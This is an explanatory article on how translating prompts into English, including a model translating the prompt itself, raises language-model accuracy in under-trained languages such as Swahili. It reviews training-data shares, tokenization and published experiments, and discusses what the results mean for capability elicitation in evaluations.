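# Why translating a prompt can help a language model in under-trained languages, and what this means for capability elicitation

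## Direct prompting, translation and elicitation: the basic terms

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Most of that text is English. The models can also work in dozens of other languages, but they tend to make more mistakes in them. For the languages a model has seen least, translating a question into English before asking it often helps, sometimes even when the model does the translating itself. This is a little odd, since a model that can translate a question correctly would seem to have understood it already. It raises the possibility that tests in those languages understate what the model can do.

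In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, a word problem in Swahili that involves one bad orange. The model tried to work out in English what the problem meant, wrote "This is confusing", ignored the bad orange and got the answer wrong. The researchers also tested the model on the same 125 easy maths problems in three ways. It got 29.3% right in Swahili, 88.0% when the correct English wording was supplied alongside the Swahili, and 96.5% when the problems were in English from the start.

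### How much of each language a model sees

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but won't reliably follow instructions. Post-training is meant to fix that. It includes instruction tuning, which is more training on examples of requests with good responses, and usually reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A model like Qwen3-4B also learns in post-training to write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before its final answer.

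*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a model that the company pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered or rewritten web pages made up the largest part of the data. A smaller part was deliberately multilingual and covered eleven languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Swahili isn't among them, so any Swahili in the training data was presumably included unintentionally with the other text.

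Few developers give the percentage of training data in each language. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases, and only two met their criterion for disclosing the mix of languages. Meta's Llama 2 met the criterion, but its successor Llama 3.1 did not.

So outsiders have to estimate each language's share of the training data. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had several base models each generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, then counted how many were in each language. They assume that a model's unprompted output resembles its training data. For Llama 2, whose real shares are public, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the real one (a rank correlation of 0.77 for one model size and 0.80 for another, where 1 is a perfect match). This supports the order of the languages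 more than the exact percentages, which are best read as rough.

The table gives some of their estimates, in per cent. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use. LLM-jp-3 comes from a Japanese project that aimed to build a Japanese model. The last column covers every language outside the ten most common in Common Crawl.

| | English | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | All outside the top ten |
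|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

The Qwen 3 row is for a base model of the same family and size as the model that had trouble with the bad orange example. Swahili is part of the final 1.0%, along with every other language outside the top ten.

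The Llama row fits a separate estimate from *UberWeb* (2026), which puts the multilingual part of the training data for Llama 3.2, a close relative, at 8% of 9 trillion tokens. That is about 100 billion tokens for each of seven languages, so a small share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text.

Even before developers select training data, the web is skewed toward English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 18.5% of people speak English, but English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 57.4% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share training data. (The Common Crawl figure varies by a few points with the crawl and the counting method.) *M-GATE* (2026) lists Tagalog at 0.010% of Common Crawl, Khmer at 0.009% and Maltese at 0.003%. Numbers of speakers don't explain these shares well. Tagalog's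 share is tiny partly because so much of the Philippine internet is in English.

Percentages are harder to find for post-training data, but it clearly leans towards English. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) calls current practice "predominantly English-centric", and *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) calls instruction-tuning data "overwhelmingly" so. The dataset that *Multi-SFT* introduces to address this has about half a million examples and covers five European languages. African languages can have very few examples. The Aya Dataset, one of the few large multilingual collections of human-written instruction examples, has 204,000 examples in 65 languages. According to *BYOL* (2026), 688 of those are in Chichewa, a major language of Malawi.

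### Low-resource languages and under-trained languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, though people often use the term for any language in which models do poorly. This differs from an under-trained language, which is one that a given model saw little of in training. A language can therefore be under-trained for one model but not for the next.

Russian can be under-trained without being low-resource. It is the second most common language in Common Crawl, yet it makes up well under 1% of the estimated training text of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. This small share seems to hurt performance. On MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems manually translated from English into ten other languages, Takase and Honda measured a larger Qwen 3 model at 95.6% in English, 86.4% in Russian and 74.4% in Swahili.

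Japanese is a clearer example because the amount of it in training data varies between models. It made up a fairly small share of Qwen 3's training data, while LLM-jp-3 was trained on a great deal of it. A later, larger model from the same project as LLM-jp-3 scored 66.0% on MGSM in Japanese and only 57.2% in English, whereas models usually score higher in English.

A low-resource language will be under-trained in nearly every general-purpose model because there is little text to train on. Swahili is low-resource, even though *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) ranks it third among African languages by number of Wikipedia articles and fourth by documents in FineWeb2, a large multilingual web corpus. All 53 African-language Wikipedias together hold less than 5% of Wikipedia's articles.

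Published studies define "high-resource" and "low-resource" languages differently. In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, which makes Arabic and Korean low-resource. Kang and colleagues use a different scheme that classes both as high-resource. Two papers can therefore report opposite results for "low-resource languages" without disagreeing about any particular language.

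A language can also be well covered at one stage of training and poorly covered at the other. Persian was the main language of 0.70% of pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, which places it in the top twenty. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) nevertheless classes it as "annotation-scarce", meaning it has little text that people have labelled or paired with correct answers. A model could learn to read such a language reasonably well but get little practice doing tasks in it.

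### Direct prompting and the translation pivots

Direct prompting means giving the model the task in its original language, with no translation step. A translation pivot means translating the input into a language the model handles better, usually English, before the model solves the task. The source of the translation matters most, because it determines whether the model has received any help.

In self-translation, the model under test writes the English itself. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, set this up in two steps. They prompted the model to translate the question, then started afresh and gave the same model only its own translation to solve. Everything in that English text came from the original question and from what the model had already learned, so the step brings in no new information. It can lose some, since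 a condition that drops out in translation is gone for good by the second step. (Strictly, there was a little help: the translation prompt included four sample translations. The procedure also costs more computing time than direct prompting.)

With external translation, a separate system translates the prompt, which adds that system's knowledge to the language model's. Etxaniz and colleagues compared their method with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model from Meta. Such systems learn from large amounts of parallel text (the same sentences in two languages), which the language model under test may never have seen. A better score after external translation may therefore owe a good deal to the translator. Liu and colleagues tested an early ChatGPT model on the lower-resource languages of MGSM, and it scored 72.7% with Google Translate but 54.1% with a version of NLLB-200. Those models are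 old now, but changing the translator moved the same model's score on the same problems by almost 19 points.

A reference translation is a trusted English version that comes with the test. Often it is the original from which the Swahili or Telugu version was made. It gives the model the correct meaning, including any part that the model or an ordinary translation system would have missed. People who write to a model in Swahili don't usually have a reference translation, so it is useful mainly to researchers, who can use it to test how well the model does the rest of the task when it doesn't have to read Swahili. But if the Swahili version of a problem contains a mistake, the reference translation also removes that mistake, which raises the model's score for a reason unrelated to the model.

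The 88.0% in the Swahili example came from reference translation. Most pivots replace the original question, but Kang and colleagues left the Swahili in place and put the English translation at the start of the reasoning trace, worded as if the model had just worked it out.

### What a test score can show

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. It matters to evaluators, who test models for companies, governments and independent institutes, because a test shows only what a model did under the conditions they tried. A model that solves a hard problem without having seen the answer is able to solve it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been asked in the wrong way. This ambiguity is a problem when a test is meant to establish that a model can't do something dangerous.

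Test conditions can matter a great deal even in English. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports results for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on a test of using software tools in conversation. The model scored 65.4% with its reasoning trace on and 35.7% with it off. An evaluator who ran only the second test would have greatly underestimated the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the same model can do when better elicited, which here was 29.7 points.

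The language of the prompt is one more condition of the test, but the 59-point difference between 29.3% and 88.0% may not all be an elicitation gap. To answer a Swahili maths problem, a model must understand the Swahili and do the maths. The English score shows that Qwen3-4B can mostly do the maths. But the reference translation supplied the meaning of the Swahili, so the jump to 88.0% does not show how much of that meaning the model could have recovered by itself.

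The question for this model and others is whether the model lacks the ability or has it but doesn't use it. If the model lacks it, a better prompt in Swahili won't help, and someone has to bring in a translator or train the model further. Otherwise, the model could have done better without outside help, and its Swahili test result was lower than its actual ability.

There are four main candidates for what goes wrong under direct prompting, and several may be at work in the same model:

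- **Understanding:** the model misreads the prompt and so works on the wrong problem.
- **Expression:** it reaches the right answer internally and then fails to write it in the language of the question.
- **Instruction training:** it knows the language from pretraining, but it learned to follow requests mostly from English examples, and that skill carries over badly.
- **Reasoning language:** it works through the steps in a language in which it reasons less well than it does in English.

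Translating a prompt into English can change all four at once. The question is now in English, the instructions usually are too, and the model then tends to reason and answer in English. A higher score after translation could therefore have any of these explanations, and telling them apart takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

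## Letting the model translate for itself

Researchers used external translation, usually called translate-test, to put questions into English for language models before they had the models do the translating. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), which introduced MGSM, translated the problems with Google Translate and then had the model work through each English version step by step.

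This procedure can produce more right answers, but a higher score is poor evidence of the model's own ability, because the outside translator may account for some of the improvement. Etxaniz and colleagues avoided this problem by having each model translate the prompts into English itself.

### The 2023 experiment

The experiments mainly used two families of models from Meta. XGLM was trained on text in many languages and came in four sizes, from 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). LLaMA was trained mostly on English and had versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. All seven were base models, so instruction tuning did not contribute to the result.

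Each model took five tests. In XStoryCloze, it had to choose the right ending to a short story, and in XCOPA, the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In XNLI, it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in PAWS-X, whether two sentences mean the same thing. On these four tests, the researchers took the candidate answer to which the model gave the highest probability, so it didn't have to write one. On the fifth, MGSM, the model saw eight solved examples and then wrote out its working.

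The four sample translations in the translation prompt were short sentences from a public collection called FLORES-200. The model wrote the most probable English token each time. If a test item had several parts, the model translated each part separately, so with XNLI it never saw the two sentences together at this stage. (This probably cost it some accuracy, since one sentence often helps to make sense of the other.)

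The table gives the average accuracy over the five tests, in per cent. The last column is for external translation with NLLB-200.

| Model | Direct prompting | Self-translation | External translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 0.6B | 39.6 | 39.9 | 43.2 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| XGLM 2.9B | 42.4 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 43.4 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 40.6 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 40.1 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
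| LLaMA 30B | 43.1 | 46.6 | 54.2 |

Self-translation raised the average for all seven models and for 15 others the researchers tried, though the smallest of those 15 gained only 0.1 points.

These scores are old and very low by present standards. Four of the tests are multiple choice, so random guessing would average about 37%. Self-translation raised LLaMA 30B from about 6 points above guessing to about 10. Its biggest gain was on XNLI, where guessing gets 33.3%. It scored 37.0% with direct prompting, 43.5% with self-translation and 47.9% on the English questions, so its own translations closed more than half of the gap between direct prompting and English.

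Self-translation helped the small XGLM models only a little. The smallest gained 0.3 points on average but did worse on three of the five tests. The next size up gained 0.6 points and did worse on two.

Gains from self-translation were larger for bigger models and, among the biggest, for high-resource languages, probably because a model has to translate fairly well before its translations help. LLaMA 30B's results on XStoryCloze, where guessing gets 50%, are consistent with this. Translating the stories into English first raised its accuracy from 58.6% to 67.0% in Chinese and from 70.8% to 74.0% in Spanish, but lowered it from 53.2% to 49.9% in Telugu. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, its translations scored 84 for Chinese, 90 for Spanish and 49 for Telugu. When NLLB-200 translated the Telugu stories instead, the same model got 66.9% of them right, so its poor translation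 was what had held it back.

The model also has to be better at the task in English. LLaMA 13B scored 35.7% on XNLI in English, barely above guessing, and self-translation raised its score on non-English inputs from 34.2% to 35.1%. No XGLM model solved more than 2.4% of the maths problems, even in English.

LLaMA 30B gained only 0.8 points on average on MGSM, largely because its Spanish score dropped from 33.2% to 9.6%. Without Spanish, the average gain is about 3.5 points, with scores rising from 7.2% to 20.8% in Japanese and from 0% to 8.0% in Bengali. The 13B model had improved in Spanish, so something probably went wrong with the larger model's Spanish translations.

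Some of LLaMA's ability in maths evidently carried over from English to Russian. LLaMA 30B learned mostly from English, yet it solved 27.2% of the Russian problems without any translation, while XGLM, whose training was much more multilingual, solved almost none. These scores count against another possibility, that a model learns each skill separately in each language and so might be unable to do maths in Russian. The gain from self-translation suggests that LLaMA's ability carried over only partly.

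### Why a gain is evidence about the model

Etxaniz and colleagues concluded from these gains that the models had more ability than direct prompting showed. Their reason, that self-translation brings in nothing new, is easier to check when written out. Let $x$ be the question in its original language, $z$ the English translation and $y$ the model's answer. Direct prompting draws an answer given the original question:

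$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed throughout. Self-translation makes two draws from the same model:

$$z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(y \mid z)$$

In the second draw the model sees only $z$, which it computed from $x$. Now let $a$ be the correct answer. A basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

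$$I(a; z) \le I(a; x)$$

where $I(a; z)$ is the mutual information, meaning how much $z$ reduces uncertainty about $a$. In other words, the translation can't contain more information about the right answer than the original question did. A solver that made perfect use of $x$ would gain nothing from $z$. If the real model does better with $z$, it wasn't making full use of the question and of its own knowledge under direct prompting.

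A gain from self-translation shows that the model, used in this way, can do at least that well, but the lack of a gain shows very little, because the model may have translated badly, as LLaMA 30B did with Telugu. The argument also doesn't cover the further 7.6 points that LLaMA 30B gained from external translation.

The inequality also applies only to the amount of information, not to the effort needed to use it. A message in cipher contains the same information as the plain text, but the plain text is much easier to work with. Translating a question may be a bit like deciphering it, because the model does part of the work and writes down the result. So the gain doesn't show that the model fully understood the question on first reading, or explain what went wrong under direct prompting.

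### Prompts and tests made by translation

The comparison was not perfectly even. Most of the tests need a template, which puts a few connecting words around the question. For XNLI, the English template joins the two sentences with "right?" followed by "Yes", "Also" or "No". Where a test had no template in the original language, the researchers put the English one through Google Translate, which they acknowledge was not ideal. Clumsy wording may therefore have lowered the scores for direct prompting but not for the English version.

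Part of the large XNLI gain in the 2023 experiment may well have come from better instructions. LLaMA 30B scored 33.6% on XNLI in Chinese, which is no better than guessing, but it could clearly read some Chinese, because it scored 62.2% on XCOPA in Chinese, where guessing gets 50%. Liu and colleagues later tested an early ChatGPT model on XNLI in lower-resource languages, leaving the questions untranslated. It scored 48.6% when the instructions were in the language of the question and 61.8% when they were in English.

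XStoryCloze avoids this problem because its template has no words, so the prompt is only the story and a possible ending. The three LLaMA models still gained between 2.2 and 2.9 points on it, while the XGLM models ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.0. So LLaMA gains something from translation that bad templates can't explain, but much less than 6.5 points.

Another worry is that human translators produced all five tests from other material, mostly English. Such tests can contain faults that translating back into English partly repairs. This doesn't undermine the argument, because the model made the repairs without help, but people may not see the same benefit with questions they wrote themselves.

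Liu and colleagues tested translation on real requests in ten languages from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. They translated the requests into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4o grade the responses. Llama-2-70B-Chat did better with translation in every language, while ChatGPT did better with the original wording in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish. Because Google Translate did the translating, the result can't show that the models had ability they weren't using. But for at least one model, English helped on real requests and not only on translated tests.

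### Translating and answering in one prompt

In *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023) proposed cross-lingual-thought prompting, which uses a single prompt to have the model translate a question and answer it. Their English template tells the model to act as an expert in the task and the language, gives it the question, and asks it to retell the question in English. The template then states the task, asks for a step-by-step answer and specifies the format of the result.

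Unlike in the two-step method, the original question stays in the model's context. The last step is now $y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, so if the model omits a condition when translating, it can still get that condition from $x$. The no-new-information argument still applies, since $z$ comes from $x$.

With this template, gpt-3.5-turbo's score on MGSM rose from 23.3% to 70.0%. Much of that gain did not come from translation, because just asking the model to reason step by step raised its score to 45.5%. The researchers also removed one instruction at a time, which gives a better measure of translation's effect. Without the instruction to retell the question in English, the score fell from 72.6% to 62.0% in Chinese and from 79.8% to 75.6% in German. The word "retell" did slightly better than "translate" (72.6% against 70.0% in Chinese), but on 250 problems that is a difference of six or seven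 answers and may be chance.

Liu and colleagues compared the template with a plain request to reason in English. On the lower-resource languages of MGSM, ChatGPT scored 50.1% with the template and 47.1% with the plain request. On the higher-resource languages, the two scores were nearly equal. An explicit English version of the question therefore seems to help only a little when the model is already reasoning in English.

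Single prompts also help answer another objection to the 2023 experiment, that its four sample translations were outside help. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) tested prompts that supplied a sentence in a related language along with worked examples, and attributed most of the benefit to the examples. Four short sentences can't teach a model much Swahili, but they might show it what kind of output to produce.

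In *Dictionary Insertion Prompting for Multilingual Reasoning on Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and Lam (2024) raised scores without giving the model any sample translations. They gave GPT-4o-mini grade-school maths problems in ten languages, including Igbo, Kazakh and Xhosa. It solved 11.0% with direct prompting, 17.4% when told to translate first, and 44.9% when told to translate and then reason step by step. In a wider test on 200 languages, the instruction to translate first raised the score in 181. These test questions were produced with the translation model NLLB-200, so the absolute scores may be too low. The study also didn't test step-by-step reasoning in the original language, so it can't show how much of the rise to 44.9% came from translation.

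The same researchers raised the score to 61.9% by inserting the English meaning of each word into the question. This isn't self-translation, because the meanings came from a dictionary that ChatGPT had prepared with access to the English originals.

They also tried a version of cross-lingual-thought prompting, which scored 1.6%. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini had too little training data in these languages. But the same model scored 44.9% on the same problems, so it seems more likely that it failed to give answers in the expected form. Whatever the cause, a prompt that worked well on one model can fail badly on another.

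### Extra computation

Self-translation makes the model generate a whole translation before starting on the answer, and models often do better when they generate more text. Perhaps any other use of the extra computation would have helped as much.

In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) tested self-translation on MGSM with Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 2024. Artetxe also worked on the 2023 experiment. They also had the models answer each question 8 or 32 times and took the most common answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over eleven languages, including English. In the last column, the question stays in its original language and the model reasons in English.

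| Model | Answers per question | Direct prompting | Self-translation | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 61.3 | 65.0 | 70.2 |

For the 14B model, one answer after self-translation beat a vote over eight direct answers, even though eight full answers should take far more compute than one translation. For the 7B model, the vote did better. When the number of answers was equal, self-translation always beat direct answering at these two sizes. It made almost no difference for the 1.5B model, which fits the 2023 finding about small models.

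So extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least in the larger model. The comparison isn't exact, because voting uses the extra computation for separate attempts, while translation uses it to prepare the question. The last column may be more informative. The 14B model gained 10.0 points by reasoning in English about the untranslated question and only 2.4 points from self-translation, so having the question in English was clearly not what helped this model most.

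A cleaner control would be to have the model reword a Swahili question in Swahili and then answer its own rewording. This takes about as much work as translating but keeps the question in Swahili. Etxaniz and colleagues didn't try it. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) uses a similar control to test whether reasoning traces differ more between languages than between two wordings of a question in the same language. Claude Opus 4.6 rewords each English question in English, and the model under test answers both versions. The rewording prompt has to ask for as little overlap with the original as possible, since a model otherwise tends to restate the question almost word for word.

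The closest evidence comes from a different task. In *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models*, Mu, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to translate German sentences and included extra versions of each sentence in the prompt. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. For German into French, extra German paraphrases lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.8, while versions in other languages raised it to 39.7. For German into English, the paraphrases lowered the score from 44.3 to 36.4, while versions in other languages left it roughly unchanged. Extra text restating the sentence was evidently not enough to help. However, ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases and NLLB-200 produced the translations, so their quality may have differed.

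Mu and colleagues also tried pivots other than English. They had ChatGPT translate XNLI questions into languages such as French, Russian and Spanish, then gave the translations to six other models. All six did better on the German questions and worse on the Chinese ones. Yi-34B went from 66.8% to 72.6% in German and from 72.0% to 68.1% in Chinese. The paper reports only the best pivot for each case, which makes the method look better, and the models didn't do their own translating. But the same step helped in one language and hurt in the other, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the gains, and the German results show that the pivot doesn't have to be English.

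In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B hard science questions, originally in English, four times each. At least one answer was right for 65.9% of questions when they repeated the English, 66.7% when they paraphrased it and 70.0% when they used four different languages. With a majority vote the order reversed, at 53.6%, 52.8% and 51.7%. Changing the language made the attempts more varied but did not improve the final answer. This is roughly what one would expect if a pivot helps by moving a question into a language the model handles better, since most of the moves here were into languages it handles less well.

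### Results on a stronger model

In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a far more capable model than any in the 2023 experiment. On Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in many languages, translation into English raised its average over ten languages from 72.5% to 81.7%. Much of this gain came from Korean, which rose from 36.1% to 84.8%. They take this as a sign that the model saw little Korean in training. But the model scored 79.9% in Bengali without translation, so a fault in the Korean prompts or in the scoring seems more likely. Without Korean, the average rose from 76.5% to 81.4%, and the biggest gains were in low-resource languages, the reverse of the 2023 pattern.

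Wu and colleagues describe the English versions as model-generated. If DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them itself, the result extends the 2023 finding to a much stronger model, and direct prompting understated its ability by about 5 points on average. If a different model wrote them, some of that gain may come from the other model's ability to translate.

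## Failures to understand the prompt

Misreading is the easiest of the four possible causes to observe, because a reasoning model usually begins by writing out its interpretation of the question. Kang and colleagues collected examples, including a Korean problem about how much shorter a candle gets between one o'clock and five if it melts by 2 centimetres an hour. Qwen3-1.7B misread the candle as a matchstick and the hour as a minute, and calculated 480 centimetres instead of 8. It then wrote that this seemed like a lot and that it might have misunderstood.

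In Swahili, Qwen3-4B had to find a fraction whose decimal expansion contains the digits 2, 5 and 1 in a row. It decided that the problem was about decimals that repeat every 2, 5 or 1 places, which is a different problem. On a physics question, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b got stuck on the word *miale*, which here means flashes of light, and tried "force", "current" and "ampere". The same question uses *kazi*, the everyday Swahili word for work, for the "function" in "wave function", and the model guessed that a wave was doing work. (The translator may deserve some of the blame for that one.)

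These aren't mistakes in maths or physics. The multiplication in the candle problem was correct.

### Rare words and fragmented words

The obvious explanation is that the words a model misunderstands rarely appear in its training data. A model learns what a word means from the passages that contain it, and there may be very few of those for a Swahili physics term. The guesses about *miale* fit this explanation, since they are all physics words but none is right.

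Another possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build one by byte-pair encoding. They start with single bytes, find the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text, merge it into a new token, and repeat this many thousands of times. Common English words end up as single tokens, but words from languages that are rare in the sample stay in pieces, sometimes single bytes, and the model has to combine the pieces to work out the meaning.

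*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted tokens for the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic needed 7.4 times as many, and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.9 times.

Models tend to answer less accurately in languages whose words are split into more tokens. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy on a multiple-choice test in 16 African languages. It fitted a line for each of ten models in each of five subjects, and in all 50 cases accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. For Llama 3.1 405B on economics questions, each extra token per word was associated with an 18.5-point drop. Only 12 of the 50 slopes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The bigger problem, which Lundin and colleagues acknowledge,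 is that languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, so the slopes don't show how much each factor contributes to the lower accuracy.

One way to separate them is to break up text in a language the model knows well. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* by giving models ordinary English test questions split into single characters. Across 20 tests, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. On GSM8K, the collection of English maths problems behind MGSM, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87.3% to 78.8%. That loss of 8.5 points is small compared with the 67-point gap between English and Swahili for Qwen3-4B.

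English may be an easy case, since a model that knows a word well can probably recognise it in pieces. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) randomly split the same text into different tokens in 27 languages. Accuracy fell by about 24% of its usual level for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. It fell more in languages that the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when the new version had almost the same number of tokens, so it comes largely from unfamiliar pieces rather than longer input.

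Their measurements of the tokenizers are also good evidence that fragmentation isn't the main problem in Swahili. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Telugu and Bengali almost into single characters, but it cuts Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, into much larger pieces. If fragmentation mattered most, Qwen3-4B should do worst in Telugu and Bengali, but in the test by Kang and colleagues it got 69.9% in Telugu, 83.2% in Bengali and 29.3% in Swahili.

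Heavy fragmentation can also have causes other than a lack of text. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) traces the splitting of Nepali to a rule that many tokenizers apply before any merging. The rule keeps letters together but doesn't count vowel signs as letters, so it splits words at every vowel sign. Changing one character class in the rule reduced Nepali from 4.78 tokens per word to 1.58. Under the old rule, raising Nepali's share of the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95% changed the number of tokens per word by only 1.7%. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) likewise found that tokenizers trained on equal amounts of text compress some languages much better than others.

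Better tokenizers have not reliably produced better models. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites controlled training runs in which tokens per word didn't always predict performance. It also cites a tokenizer designed to use as few tokens as possible, which gave no improvement. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares how models internally represent their role as an assistant in different languages. A language's share of Common Crawl still predicted the differences after controlling for tokens per word. This is some evidence that the amount of training data matters, but it is indirect because representing the assistant role is very different from reading a maths problem. Too little training data in a language is probably the main cause of misreading, and splitting words into many tokens makes it somewhat worse.

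### How much of the gap is misreading

Kang and colleagues set out to measure how often misreading causes failures, since a few examples can't show this. They divide a reasoning model's work into three steps. The model first understands the question, in effect by translating it into the main language of its reasoning trace, then reasons in that language, and finally answers in the language of the question. The trace is mostly English whatever the question's language, probably because training rewards right answers and models get more of them when they reason in English.

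Placing a reference translation at the start of the trace corrects failures to understand the prompt. To correct failures in writing the response, the researchers took the answer from the trace instead of the response. A model that worked out the right number but wrote it incorrectly in Swahili would then be marked correct.

For a language $l$, let $S_0(l)$ be the model's ordinary accuracy, $S_U(l)$ its accuracy with the reference translation, $S_T(l)$ its accuracy when the answer comes from the trace, and $S_{UT}(l)$ its accuracy with both changes. The gap to explain is the distance from the model's best language:

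$$H(l) = S_0^{\max} - S_0(l)$$

The two changes may overlap, in which case the credit each one gets depends on which comes first. The researchers therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the possible orders:

$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\big]$$

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_T - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_U)\big]$$

Here $\phi_U$ is the part of the gap due to understanding and $\phi_T$ the part due to writing the response. If either comes out negative, it counts as zero. Whatever is left goes to reasoning:

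$$\phi_R = H - \phi_U - \phi_T$$

The easy problems that Qwen3-4B attempted in Swahili come from Polymath-Low, which draws on MGSM. It scored 29.3% on them, 67.2 points below its score in English, its best language. Taking the answer from the trace raised the Swahili score only to 31.7%, while translating the prompt raised it to 88.0%. With both changes, it scored 90.1%.

$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(88.0 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 31.7)\big] \approx 58.6$$

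$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(31.7 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 88.0)\big] \approx 2.3$$

That leaves about 6.4 points for reasoning. Understanding accounts for 87% of the gap, and writing the response for about 3%.

The pattern is different in German, where the gap is only 8.5 points. The same formulas attribute 1.9 of those points to understanding and nearly all the rest to reasoning. But "reasoning" is only the remainder, so it could include the effect of German instructions or of a fault in the German version of a problem, as well as any real weakness in the model's reasoning.

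The researchers ran the same test on other models. The table gives accuracy on Polymath-Low in per cent.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili with reference translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 |

English accuracy barely changes between the 1.7B and 14B models, while Swahili accuracy rises tenfold. On problems this easy, the larger models are mostly just better at Swahili. The benefit of the translation shrinks from about 60 points to 19, so today's largest models presumably misread Swahili much less often. They may still misread languages they have seen even less of.

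In English, Qwen3-4B's accuracy falls as the problems get harder, from 96.5% on the easy set to 74.7% on the medium set and 53.9% on the hard set. In Swahili, its accuracy on the same sets is 29.3%, 45.6% and 28.8%, so it does better on exam and entry-level competition problems than on school word problems. This is probably because the medium problems contain less ordinary language, which makes up 46% of their text, compared with 88% in the easy set and 61% in the hard set. Most of the rest is mathematical notation, which looks much the same in any language.

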